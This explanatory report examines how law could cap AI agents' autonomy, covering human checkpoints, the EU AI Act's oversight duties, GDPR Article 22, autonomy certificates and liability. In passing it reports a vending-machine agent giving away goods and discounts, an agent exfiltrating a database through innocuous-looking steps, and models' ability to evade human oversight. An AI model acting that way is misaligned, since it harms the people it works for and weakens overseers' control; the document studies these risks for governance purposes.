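# Could Law Limit the Autonomy of AI Agents? Oversight Rules, Licences and Liability

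## Agents, modular deployment and the ways law could limit autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment account. Companies sell agents for tasks such as bookkeeping, programming and shopping, and have strong commercial reasons to let them do more of each job unsupervised. Law could counter this by obliging companies to supervise their agents, requiring a person's approval before particular actions, licensing agents according to how independently they act, or making someone liable when an agent causes harm. It is an open question whether any of these measures could keep AI in use mainly as bounded components that do short tasks under human direction.

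### One invoice, two designs

Before a company pays a supplier's invoice, its accounts department compares the invoice with the purchase order, which records what the company ordered, and the goods receipt, which records what arrived. Accountants call this three-way matching. If the documents agree, a clerk posts the invoice to the ledger and the company pays. Otherwise, somebody has to find out why they differ.

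A company can automate invoice processing in pieces. One component reads the invoice and extracts the figures, another does the matching, a third suggests a tax code, and a clerk checks each result before passing it on. This is modular deployment, in which separate AI components do short, bounded tasks and their outputs go to a person or into a fixed workflow. The catalogue of components in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) has separate entries for invoice capture, matching, exceptions, fraud detection and tax codes. Most of the entries are labelled "agent", a word the industry uses loosely. The system in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) divides the work further. It split the checking of one $47,832.15 invoice against a contract into eight small actions and had five AI workers vote on the results. One of the five added up a column wrongly when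 totalling the discrepancies, so the system brought in more voters. It settled the total by a vote of eight to one and found an overcharge of $234.18. The last action recommended whether to approve the invoice but did not pay it.

In the other design, one agent does the whole job. In a task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, the agent receives six supplier invoices, matches each line by line, posts only those that match in full and submits a report on the rest. When it first opens one of the goods receipts, a correction for rejected units arrives, and an invoice that would have matched no longer does. No clerk is involved between the steps, so the agent has to take account of the change itself.

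The two designs differ in autonomy, meaning how much an agent does without a person deciding, approving or watching. Autonomy is distinct from capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision and grade it in five levels by the role left to the user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do sums has a lot if it runs unsupervised all day. This distinction is useful for law because a rule could restrict what an agent does alone without making the underlying AI any weaker.

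Human checkpoints also differ from human oversight. At a checkpoint, an agent must stop until a person approves, changes or rejects its next action. Microsoft's Payables Agent, for example, stops when it cannot identify a vendor and needs a person's approval before it creates a new vendor record. Human oversight is broader and requires that a person be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system. A finance manager who reads the agent's log each evening and can switch it off exercises oversight, even without approving any payments.

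*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of an error that a checkpoint might catch. An agent processes a $45,000 invoice by following the company's written procedure, which is out of date. Current policy requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000. The vendor's record carries a flag for that review, and the purchase order lists procurement's approval as pending, but the old procedure never mentions the flag, and the agent treats the invoice as matched. A clerk who knew the current policy would probably have stopped the invoice, though one following the same old procedure might not have.

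Modular deployment does not guarantee that a person is involved. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies automations on n8n, a platform where users wire AI models to other software, and finds that most of them connect the model's output to an action with no explicit human step. One of its cases, an invoice-tracking workflow, does include some human review. Software turns the uploaded file into text, the model extracts the details, fixed code looks for duplicates and matches the result against a database, and a person sees only the invoices that meet certain conditions. So a company can cut a job into small pieces and still leave people out of it, and a law that required jobs to be divided this way would not by itself ensure that people make the decisions.

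### Why companies favour autonomy

The simplest reason is labour. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, let AI do it and check the result, or let AI run several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last. If the chain has failed, the AI tries again. The expected human time for a chain is therefore the time needed to check the final step, divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

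Their numerical example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's work | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, it does the first two by hand and gives only the third to AI, at a total cost of 35.4. If it has AI do all three in a chain, the cost is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The firm therefore gives AI the middle step, even though AI fails at it seven times in ten, because keeping a person there would break the chain.

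Under the same formula, the cost added by a legal checkpoint depends heavily on where it falls. If a law required a person to check the result of the second step, the cost would rise from 15.6 to only about 16.7. If it required a check after the first step, where checking takes as long as doing the work, the cost would return to 35.4, erasing the whole saving. The model assumes that a failure leads only to another round of checking, but a payment to the wrong account is harder to correct.

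Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in data on real work. They found that AI-executed steps occur next to one another more often than expected by chance, and that AI is more likely to execute similar steps when it also executes the neighbouring ones. These findings fit the theory but do not prove that avoiding checks is the cause.

Requiring a person to handle part of a task adds delay as well as wages. An invoice that waits overnight for a clerk takes a day to process however fast the software is. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares AI that can work by itself with AI that may only advise people, and finds that total output is higher in the first case. However, the least knowledgeable workers tend to gain more from AI that only advises, because it helps them with hard problems and does not compete for their jobs. A limit on autonomy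 would therefore reduce output, but these workers would have reason to support it. The comparison covers output and incomes but not harm from agents' mistakes.

### Drexler's services and Branwen's reply

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has made the fullest argument that modular deployment need not be a passing stage, despite the strong pressure towards autonomy. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responds to a common picture of advanced AI as a single, self-improving agent with goals of its own. It proposes that AI could instead develop as a growing collection of services. An entry on the online forum LessWrong, *AI Services (CAIS)*, defines such a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

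The argument starts from the premise that people want AI to provide services, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. None of these services needs every ability that AI could have. Existing services can develop new ones, since AI research is itself a set of tasks that AI can increasingly perform. A complete collection of services could therefore do whatever a single general agent could do, so the agent would add little value. The collection would also be easier to control, because engineers can test each part separately and use one part to check another.

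Drexler accepted that competition would push people to hand over tactical decisions where speed matters, as in missile defence or financial trading. He saw little such pressure for strategic decisions, arguing that a system able to make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options and let a person choose. He considered human oversight part of the product in design work, since the point is to find out what the client wants.

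Safety is the main reason anyone would want modular deployment to last. A system whose task ends when an invoice is matched need not have open-ended goals, so it may have no reason to acquire resources or prevent its own shutdown. Even if an AI did have aims of its own, short tasks and frequent human decisions would give it fewer chances to pursue them unseen. But limiting how a model is used does not determine how its developer trained it, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective tends in itself to produce agent-like behaviour.

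The best-known argument on the other side is the writer Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. Branwen's first objection is economic. As a machine gets faster, human review accounts for a growing share of the delay. If review takes up half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess matches between human-computer teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games.

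The second objection is that agents end up more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and what to look up will learn more than one that passively receives what people give it. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict human moves, but it had to play against itself to get from professional to superhuman strength. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so function as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It also covers only performance, and an agent that performs better can still do more damage when it goes wrong.

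The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, even though Branwen lists Drexler's report as an opposing view. Drexler argued against a single general agent with open-ended goals, and his scheme allows agents with stable, limited tasks. An autonomous invoice agent would count as one of his services. Branwen's argument was about the person who stands between the AI's output and the action. Both could be right, in which case there would be many specialised systems and few people approving what they do. The n8n workflows already look like that. If so, the market may produce specialised systems without help from the law, but keeping the decision with a human would need legal support.

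Drexler also conceded that he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that he thought somebody would likely build such agents unless actively prevented. Both concessions matter for anyone drafting a statute.

### Four levers and five tests

An autonomy cap is any legal rule that forbids AI agents from acting beyond a given degree of autonomy, or makes doing so too costly. The rule can apply to the developer (the company that builds the model or agent) or the deployer (the organisation or person that puts it to use). There are four main ways to impose such a cap.

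| Lever | What the law would require | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight duty | A person can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | A finance manager follows the agent's log and can halt payments |
| Mandatory checkpoint | The agent stops at set points until a person decides | A clerk approves every payment above a fixed sum |
| Licence or autonomy limit | Developer or deployer needs permission for agents above a set level of autonomy | The company needs a certificate before the agent may pay alone |
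| Liability | Developer or deployer pays for harm the agent causes | One of them covers money that the agent sent to a fraudster |

Liability takes two main forms. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was, although product liability law usually requires the victim to show that the product was defective. Neither form bans unsupervised agents, so a company can still run one if it is willing to pay any damages it owes.

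How far any of the four could limit agents depends first on whether autonomy itself triggers it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines an AI system as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, a class that depends on the product or the area of use. A tool that only ranks job applicants can be subject to those obligations, while an agent that pays suppliers unsupervised is not.

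The next question is whether the rule covers most deployments or only a few sensitive ones. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education and the administration of justice. The list does not include ordinary bookkeeping, which much office work resembles.

A rule can apply directly to autonomy and still not change what companies do if it costs them less than autonomy saves. In the three-step example above, the chain saves about 20 units of labour per run, so a company that expects to pay an average of 5 units in damages per run will keep the chain and pay the damages. A company cannot lawfully pay to skip a mandatory checkpoint, but whether it complies depends on the penalty for skipping the checkpoint and the chance of getting caught.

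A company could comply with an oversight rule in form only. People tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes the ideal case as one where users make few or no corrections to the agent's drafts. That is a sensible aim for a product, but a supervisor who has approved a hundred correct drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, and the company's records will look the same whether the supervisor reads it or not.

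Limits on autonomy also have to be enforceable. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and penalties may work poorly on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A fine does not deter software, so regulators have to hold a person or company responsible, and they need records to do that. Some products already keep such records. Microsoft, for example, gives its invoice agent its own user identity, so the accounts show which entries it made. An inspector could use these records to check that someone approved each payment. It would be much harder to find an agent that a company runs inside its own systems without keeping records.

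## What laws already require of human oversight

The EU AI Act imposes a general duty of human oversight and names autonomy as a factor in that duty. A company selling or using an agent in Europe must work out whether the agent is an AI system, whether it is high-risk, and what oversight it then needs. The high-risk duties have been postponed and will begin in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products.

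### How the Act classifies an agent

Almost every agent passes the first step, because the Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that books a flight clearly fits. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that agents are not a separate category, but that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

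Few legal duties apply to an agent just because it is an AI system. Developers may not build agents that harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and since August 2026 transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Neither set of rules requires anyone to supervise the agent.

The oversight duty applies only to high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Robot-assisted surgery is an example. A system can also be high-risk if it falls under Annex III, which lists areas such as employment, but only the specific uses named under each area count.

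The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how officials read these rules. The draft is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which officials would determine from everything the provider (the Act's word for the developer) publishes about the system, including instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

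The European Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it is high-risk under Annex III, and says human involvement does not affect the classification. An employer cannot take a CV-ranking tool out of the high-risk class by leaving the final choice to a recruiter, and an agent does not become high-risk just because it acts unsupervised.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past human decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. The provider itself judges whether the system qualifies. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, is never exempt.

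This exemption comes closer than anything else in the Act to rewarding modular deployment. A component that turns visa applications into text and files them in fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" cannot. A company would not benefit from splitting one decision-making system into several components, because the European Commission would treat components that together materially influence a decision about a person as a single high-risk system. The draft expressly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. To benefit from the exemption, a company has to leave the assessment to people, or at least to something outside the AI system.

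### A coding agent, a CV-screening agent and a purchasing agent

The class of an agent can change with quite small differences in what its developer offers it for.

| Agent | Outside the high-risk class, or exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Offered consistently for software development only | Offered for work of any kind, with no consistent exclusion of listed uses |
| CV screening | Files CVs in a database, schedules interviews | Scores, ranks or filters applicants |
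| Purchasing | Compares offers from companies | Ranks self-employed people who compete for work |

Software development is not a listed use, but the coding agent is hard to classify because it can do many other tasks. Suppose its developer advertises it as able to do anything a person can do at a computer, shows it sorting job applicants in a demonstration video, and excludes recruitment only in the terms of service. The European Commission would treat that agent as high-risk, because the exclusion contradicts the advertising and the video. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that this presumption may be hard to rebut.

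The developer can meet that standard without changing the agent, by rewriting its sales material, examples and instructions so that they all confine the agent to software. The agent could still write, test and release code for days without asking anyone. It would become high-risk if it began to evaluate the programmers. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include one that allocates cases to a law firm's associates according to their billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to email. An agent that assigned programming tasks based on each colleague's past speed would be very similar.

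A customer can also turn an agent into a high-risk system. An employer that adapts a coding agent to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the original developer must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The developer is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk use, which gives developers another reason to write narrow instructions.

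The CV-screening agent is the clearest case, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that lists the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. To take the agent out of the high-risk class, the developer would have to remove all scoring and ranking. The agent could still put CVs into a searchable database, check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, and arrange interviews.

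The listed high-risk uses do not cover a purchasing agent that orders paper and laptops from wholesalers, an agent that suggests flights and hotels to employees who remain free to book their own, or a tool that assesses the credit of companies only. However, the European Commission does count a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers, because the ranking affects who gets work. By the same reasoning, a company's purchasing agent might become high-risk if it starts choosing freelance designers. Restricting the agent to offers from companies would probably reverse this, but having a manager approve each choice would not.

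The EU AI Act's human oversight duty does not depend on the size of the possible loss. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Annex III of the Act does not list running a shop, so the oversight duty would not apply to an agent of this kind, however much money it lost.

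### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is the main provision for high-risk agents. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The Act then describes the person who does the overseeing. The system must enable that person, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

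- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Every item on the list describes something the overseer must be able to do. For example, the overseer must be able to reverse a decision, but does not have to look at each decision before it takes effect.

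The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must use the system according to its instructions, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. The deployer must also tell people if such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

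Compliance would require substantial engineering for the CV-screening agent. Recruiters would need a screen that shows why one applicant ranks above another, since a bare score is hard to interpret or challenge. They would also need a way to spot anomalies, such as a sudden fall in the number of women on the shortlist. To meet the duty to make outputs reversible, the employer might hold rejection letters for a while before sending them. The stop function should leave no application half processed. The employer would also have to train the recruiters and give them authority to overrule the agent. Even with these measures, the agent could still rank ten thousand applicants overnight and reject most of them before anyone comes to work.

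The Act requires a human check before action in one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Under a related provision in Article 26, police searching recorded material may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output.

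### Whether oversight "commensurate" with autonomy sets a limit

The Act comes closest to regulating autonomy directly in Article 14, which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A company can meet this requirement by adding oversight or by reducing autonomy. The requirement sets no maximum level of autonomy for agents.

The two-person rule supports this reading, because the legislators required a checkpoint for biometric matches but left it out of the general duty. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, likewise advises companies that letting people intervene in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. In its view, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the testing and governance must be. So an agent may have more autonomy if it has more safeguards.

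AESIA's guide also gives some support for a limit on full autonomy. It advises that a human must be present at some point in the process and that the transfer of control to AI "cannot be total". One of its examples is a smart insulin pump that proposes the wrong dose because a sensor has failed. If no doctor supervises the prescription, the patient injects that dose. The guide is not binding, but this minimum follows naturally from the text of Article 14, because a system that nobody can effectively oversee does not comply, whatever else its developer does. The Act therefore permits any degree of autonomy at which a trained person can still follow the system, overrule it and stop it safely.

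Some practitioners would interpret the duty as requiring more. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a Commission-hosted forum, argues that oversight of agents must cover each consequential action. An agent that may read, export and delete data can steal a database through three steps that each look harmless, and a check before deployment would miss this. Sirkkavaara, who promotes a software tool for the purpose, proposes that each such action be allowed, refused or referred to a person, and that the decision be recorded. Another participant objected that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Even Sirkkavaara's scheme, the strictest of these readings, would refer only a small share of actions to a person, leaving most of an agent's work without human supervision as it happens.

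### Duties on the model underneath

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the broadly capable models on which most agents run. These rules apply whatever the agent is for, so the coding agent and the purchasing agent may both fall outside Annex III and still run on a regulated model.

The heavier duties fall on models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate such a model individually, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use among the criteria. This is the Act's clearest example of autonomy helping to trigger a duty. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's dangers, but the designation does not restrict how independently the model may act.

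A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers who sign the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. They must test a model as people will use it, including as an agent with tools and a goal to pursue over time. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model. The code also lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk. In mid-2026 it had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused to sign.

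In principle, a developer could find that its model is too dangerous to act alone and release it only in a more limited form, which would be an autonomy cap set by the company itself. The code does not specify when a developer must do this. Gardhouse and colleagues find little in the code about controlling agents in particular: no oversight protocols, no model-level emergency stop, and only a brief reference to making the model's reasoning visible.

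### The argument that the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the legislators had in mind systems with a stable purpose and predictable behaviour, whose outputs a person reads before anything happens. Agents break each of these assumptions, and the effect is most serious for oversight.

Part of the problem is practical. People cannot follow events in real time when an agent works much faster than they do or directs other agents. A stop button helps only if somebody can recognise when to press it, and an agent in a novel situation may go wrong in a way that nobody specified beforehand. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. A recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the list, but once an agent has sent money abroad or published a confidential file, a button cannot undo it. Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 14 naive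 for presupposing that these controls are feasible.

They also point out that the relevant knowledge is split between companies. The firm that builds a recruitment agent must help overseers interpret its output, but it usually rents the underlying model from another developer, whose disclosure duties are too general to help much. The model's developer cannot foresee what will happen once the model is connected to particular tools. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing four regulatory regimes, including British financial regulation. The user of an agent sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means. Regulation normally holds people responsible for what they can foresee and control, but the user may be unable to foresee or control the means the agent chooses.

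The most specific criticism, from Gardhouse and colleagues, is that providers must design for oversight and specify measures, but deployers have no clear duty to put those measures into practice. Deployers must appoint competent people, follow the instructions in general terms, and monitor the agent. If this is right, the company closest to the agent's actions has the weakest obligation.

A court could easily read Article 26 of the Act as requiring deployers to implement the oversight measures that a provider specifies, a duty that Gardhouse and colleagues think is missing. The article requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use, which would normally include those measures. It also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes sense only if deployers are supposed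 to implement them. The duty would still be only as strict as the instructions, and a provider that wants to sell an agent has little reason to prescribe a large supervising staff.

The European Commission's draft guidelines address another part of the criticism with their rules on broadly marketed and split systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues themselves welcome the clarification about general-purpose systems. In its statement on agents, the Commission describes its own thinking as "only preliminary at this stage".

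The practical objections about speed and reversal are harder to answer, but they can also support the opposite conclusion, that Article 14 already limits agents' autonomy. If nobody can effectively oversee a certain kind of agent, a provider cannot lawfully sell it for a high-risk use. The provider would have to slow the agent down, add checkpoints before irreversible actions, or stay out of recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can impose significant costs and undermine the main attraction of an agent, as one would expect of a limit on autonomy.

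Whether Article 14 will work like that depends on who decides whether oversight is effective. For most high-risk systems, the provider makes that assessment itself and needs no regulator's approval before selling the product. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives it room to be lenient. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that could limit this leniency. The standard on accuracy is not an encouraging precedent, however. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it sets out metrics and methods but no threshold that a system must reach. Reading the Act as a cap on autonomy is legally sound, but enforcing that cap would require a market surveillance authority willing to tell a company that its agent is too autonomous to sell.

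### Laws that reserve a decision for a person

Other laws forbid leaving certain decisions that matter to an individual entirely to a machine, whatever kind of software is involved. They cover a narrow set of decisions, but for those they can require human approval, which the AI Act mostly does not.

The oldest and broadest of them is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. So the CV-screening agent that rejects applicants overnight may comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still break the GDPR.

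A company may automate the decision under three exceptions: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. A human then reviews the decision only after it is made and only on request, which costs a company much less than reviewing every case.

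European data protection authorities decided early on that a company can't get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. Their guidelines on Article 22 require the human involvement to be meaningful and more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a bank refused her loan application, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the method but would not disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that the bank made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case had found that a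 poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it would not have to. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it.

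A nominal signature therefore does not satisfy Article 22, and in some circumstances even a sincere one may fail. The bank's loan officer had real authority, but the score still counted as the decision because the officer nearly always followed it. The same reasoning would threaten a recruitment arrangement in which a specialist company's agent ranks the applicants and the employer simply interviews the top five. The judgment leaves open how often a person must depart from the machine's recommendation before the decision counts as their own. Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals, so it does not apply when a coding agent deletes a database or a purchasing agent picks the wrong wholesaler.

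China has a similar general rule. Under Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it significantly affects their rights and interests, and can demand an explanation. The rule applies to an agent as to any other software. It leaves the same gap as the European rule, because it does not define how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. China's 2022 rules on online medical care are stricter. They forbid AI to replace doctors in providing treatment and ban automatically generated prescriptions. On that wording, a doctor could not make such a prescription lawful by signing it.

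California's health insurance law specifies more exactly what the person must do. Since January 2025, insurers may not let AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

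A physician who signs a batch of denials without opening the files breaks this law, which requires more than a signature. The violation is hard to prove, however, because the statute sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. An insurer could have an agent assemble each file, draft the denial and pass it to a physician who has many more to get through that day. The law restricts only software that refuses care, so insurers remain free to automate approvals. This makes the law cheaper to obey and directs physicians' time to the cases where a mistake would leave a patient without treatment.

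Illinois has set the strictest limits on AI in therapy. An August 2025 law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and restricts what they may delegate to AI. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for some supporting tasks such as keeping records, if they take full responsibility. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

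A hasty approval of the treatment plan might go unnoticed, as it might in California. But the law bans AI from holding conversations with clients, even under supervision. No provision in these statutes comes closer to confining AI to bounded tasks under human direction, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at whether a person or an AI is talking to the client. The law does, however, exempt self-help material that is open to the public and does not claim to be therapy. A company can therefore keep its chatbot outside the ban by taking care over what it says the product is for, much as the developer of a coding agent stays outside Annex III.

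## Proposals to license agents or limit their autonomy by level

A licence tied to autonomy would depend on how much an agent does without a person, whereas most of the rules described so far depend on what the agent is for or whom it makes decisions about. Researchers, advocacy groups and a US senator have proposed schemes that go some way towards this, and Singapore has published official guidance.

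### Five roles for the user

The most detailed scale has five levels and comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. They illustrate every level with the same agent, using the same model and tools to handle the same request for a report on generative AI use in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report | What the user can do |
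|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summaries and code while the user does the research | Directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises papers while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and takes over any of the agent's tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
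| 4 | Approver | Chooses its own sources and data, stopping for a password or to confirm the format | Approves or rejects when the agent stops |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report from the original request alone | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 can differ only in how the agent words a question. When preparing a report, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent chooses a short document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm that choice. A statute that capped agents at level 3 would have to distinguish between those two questions.

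Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of level 5 autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors accumulate over many steps when nobody corrects them. They think it might be justified when people understand the material so poorly that their involvement makes the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

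### How an autonomy certificate would work

The essay's proposal for governing agents is an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would apply to one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a private company. The procedure has four steps:

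1. The developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent never acts above a stated level.
2. The certifier runs its own private tests. If the agent does not behave as the developer described, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
3. If the agent passes, the certifier issues the certificate, and the developer stores it with the agent's metadata so that other developers and other agents can read it.
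4. When the developer changes the agent or moves it to a new environment, it applies again. Minor changes could go through a faster review.

Suppose a company wants a level 4 certificate for an invoice agent. Its autonomy case might show that the agent stops for approval whenever a supplier's bank details change, and the certifier would then try to make the agent pay a changed account without approval. If the company later connected the agent to a system for international transfers, it would have to renew the certificate, because a new tool creates new situations in which the agent should stop.

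The certificate would help evaluators decide what to test. They could focus on long-term planning for an agent at level 4 or 5, and on whether it asks for help at the right moments for one at level 2 or 3. The certificate would also help engineers who combine agents from different developers. If they used only level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions. A group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

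In all of these uses, the certificate only provides information. It would cap autonomy only if agents above a certain level were banned by law or refused by an insurer or customer, and the essay does not propose which levels to allow for which jobs. Anyone enforcing such a cap would also need to know that a certificate belonged to the agent presenting it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore combines certificates that others could verify and the issuer could revoke with identifiers for individual agents and a link to a responsible person or company.

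### Other designs, from registration to guidance

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) recommends that the US Congress create an "Autonomy Passport", a federal registration for powerful agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, uses autonomy levels to divide liability between users and developers. The brief builds on a scale that Soder, Smakman and co-authors presented at a 2024 workshop. Cihon's *Chilling autonomy* proposes using existing laws to push developers towards agents that people can oversee. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, register companies whose agents act for consumers online.

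| Design | Who decides | What triggers the duty | What it forbids | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | Independent certifier | Developer's application | Operating above the certified level | None |
| Autonomy Passport | Federal government | Ability to handle money, control devices, run code or similar | Release without registration; some high-stakes actions without a professional's approval | None; advice to Congress |
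| Interface's scale | Mainly courts and insurers | Harm caused by an agent | Nothing | None; a guide to applying liability law |
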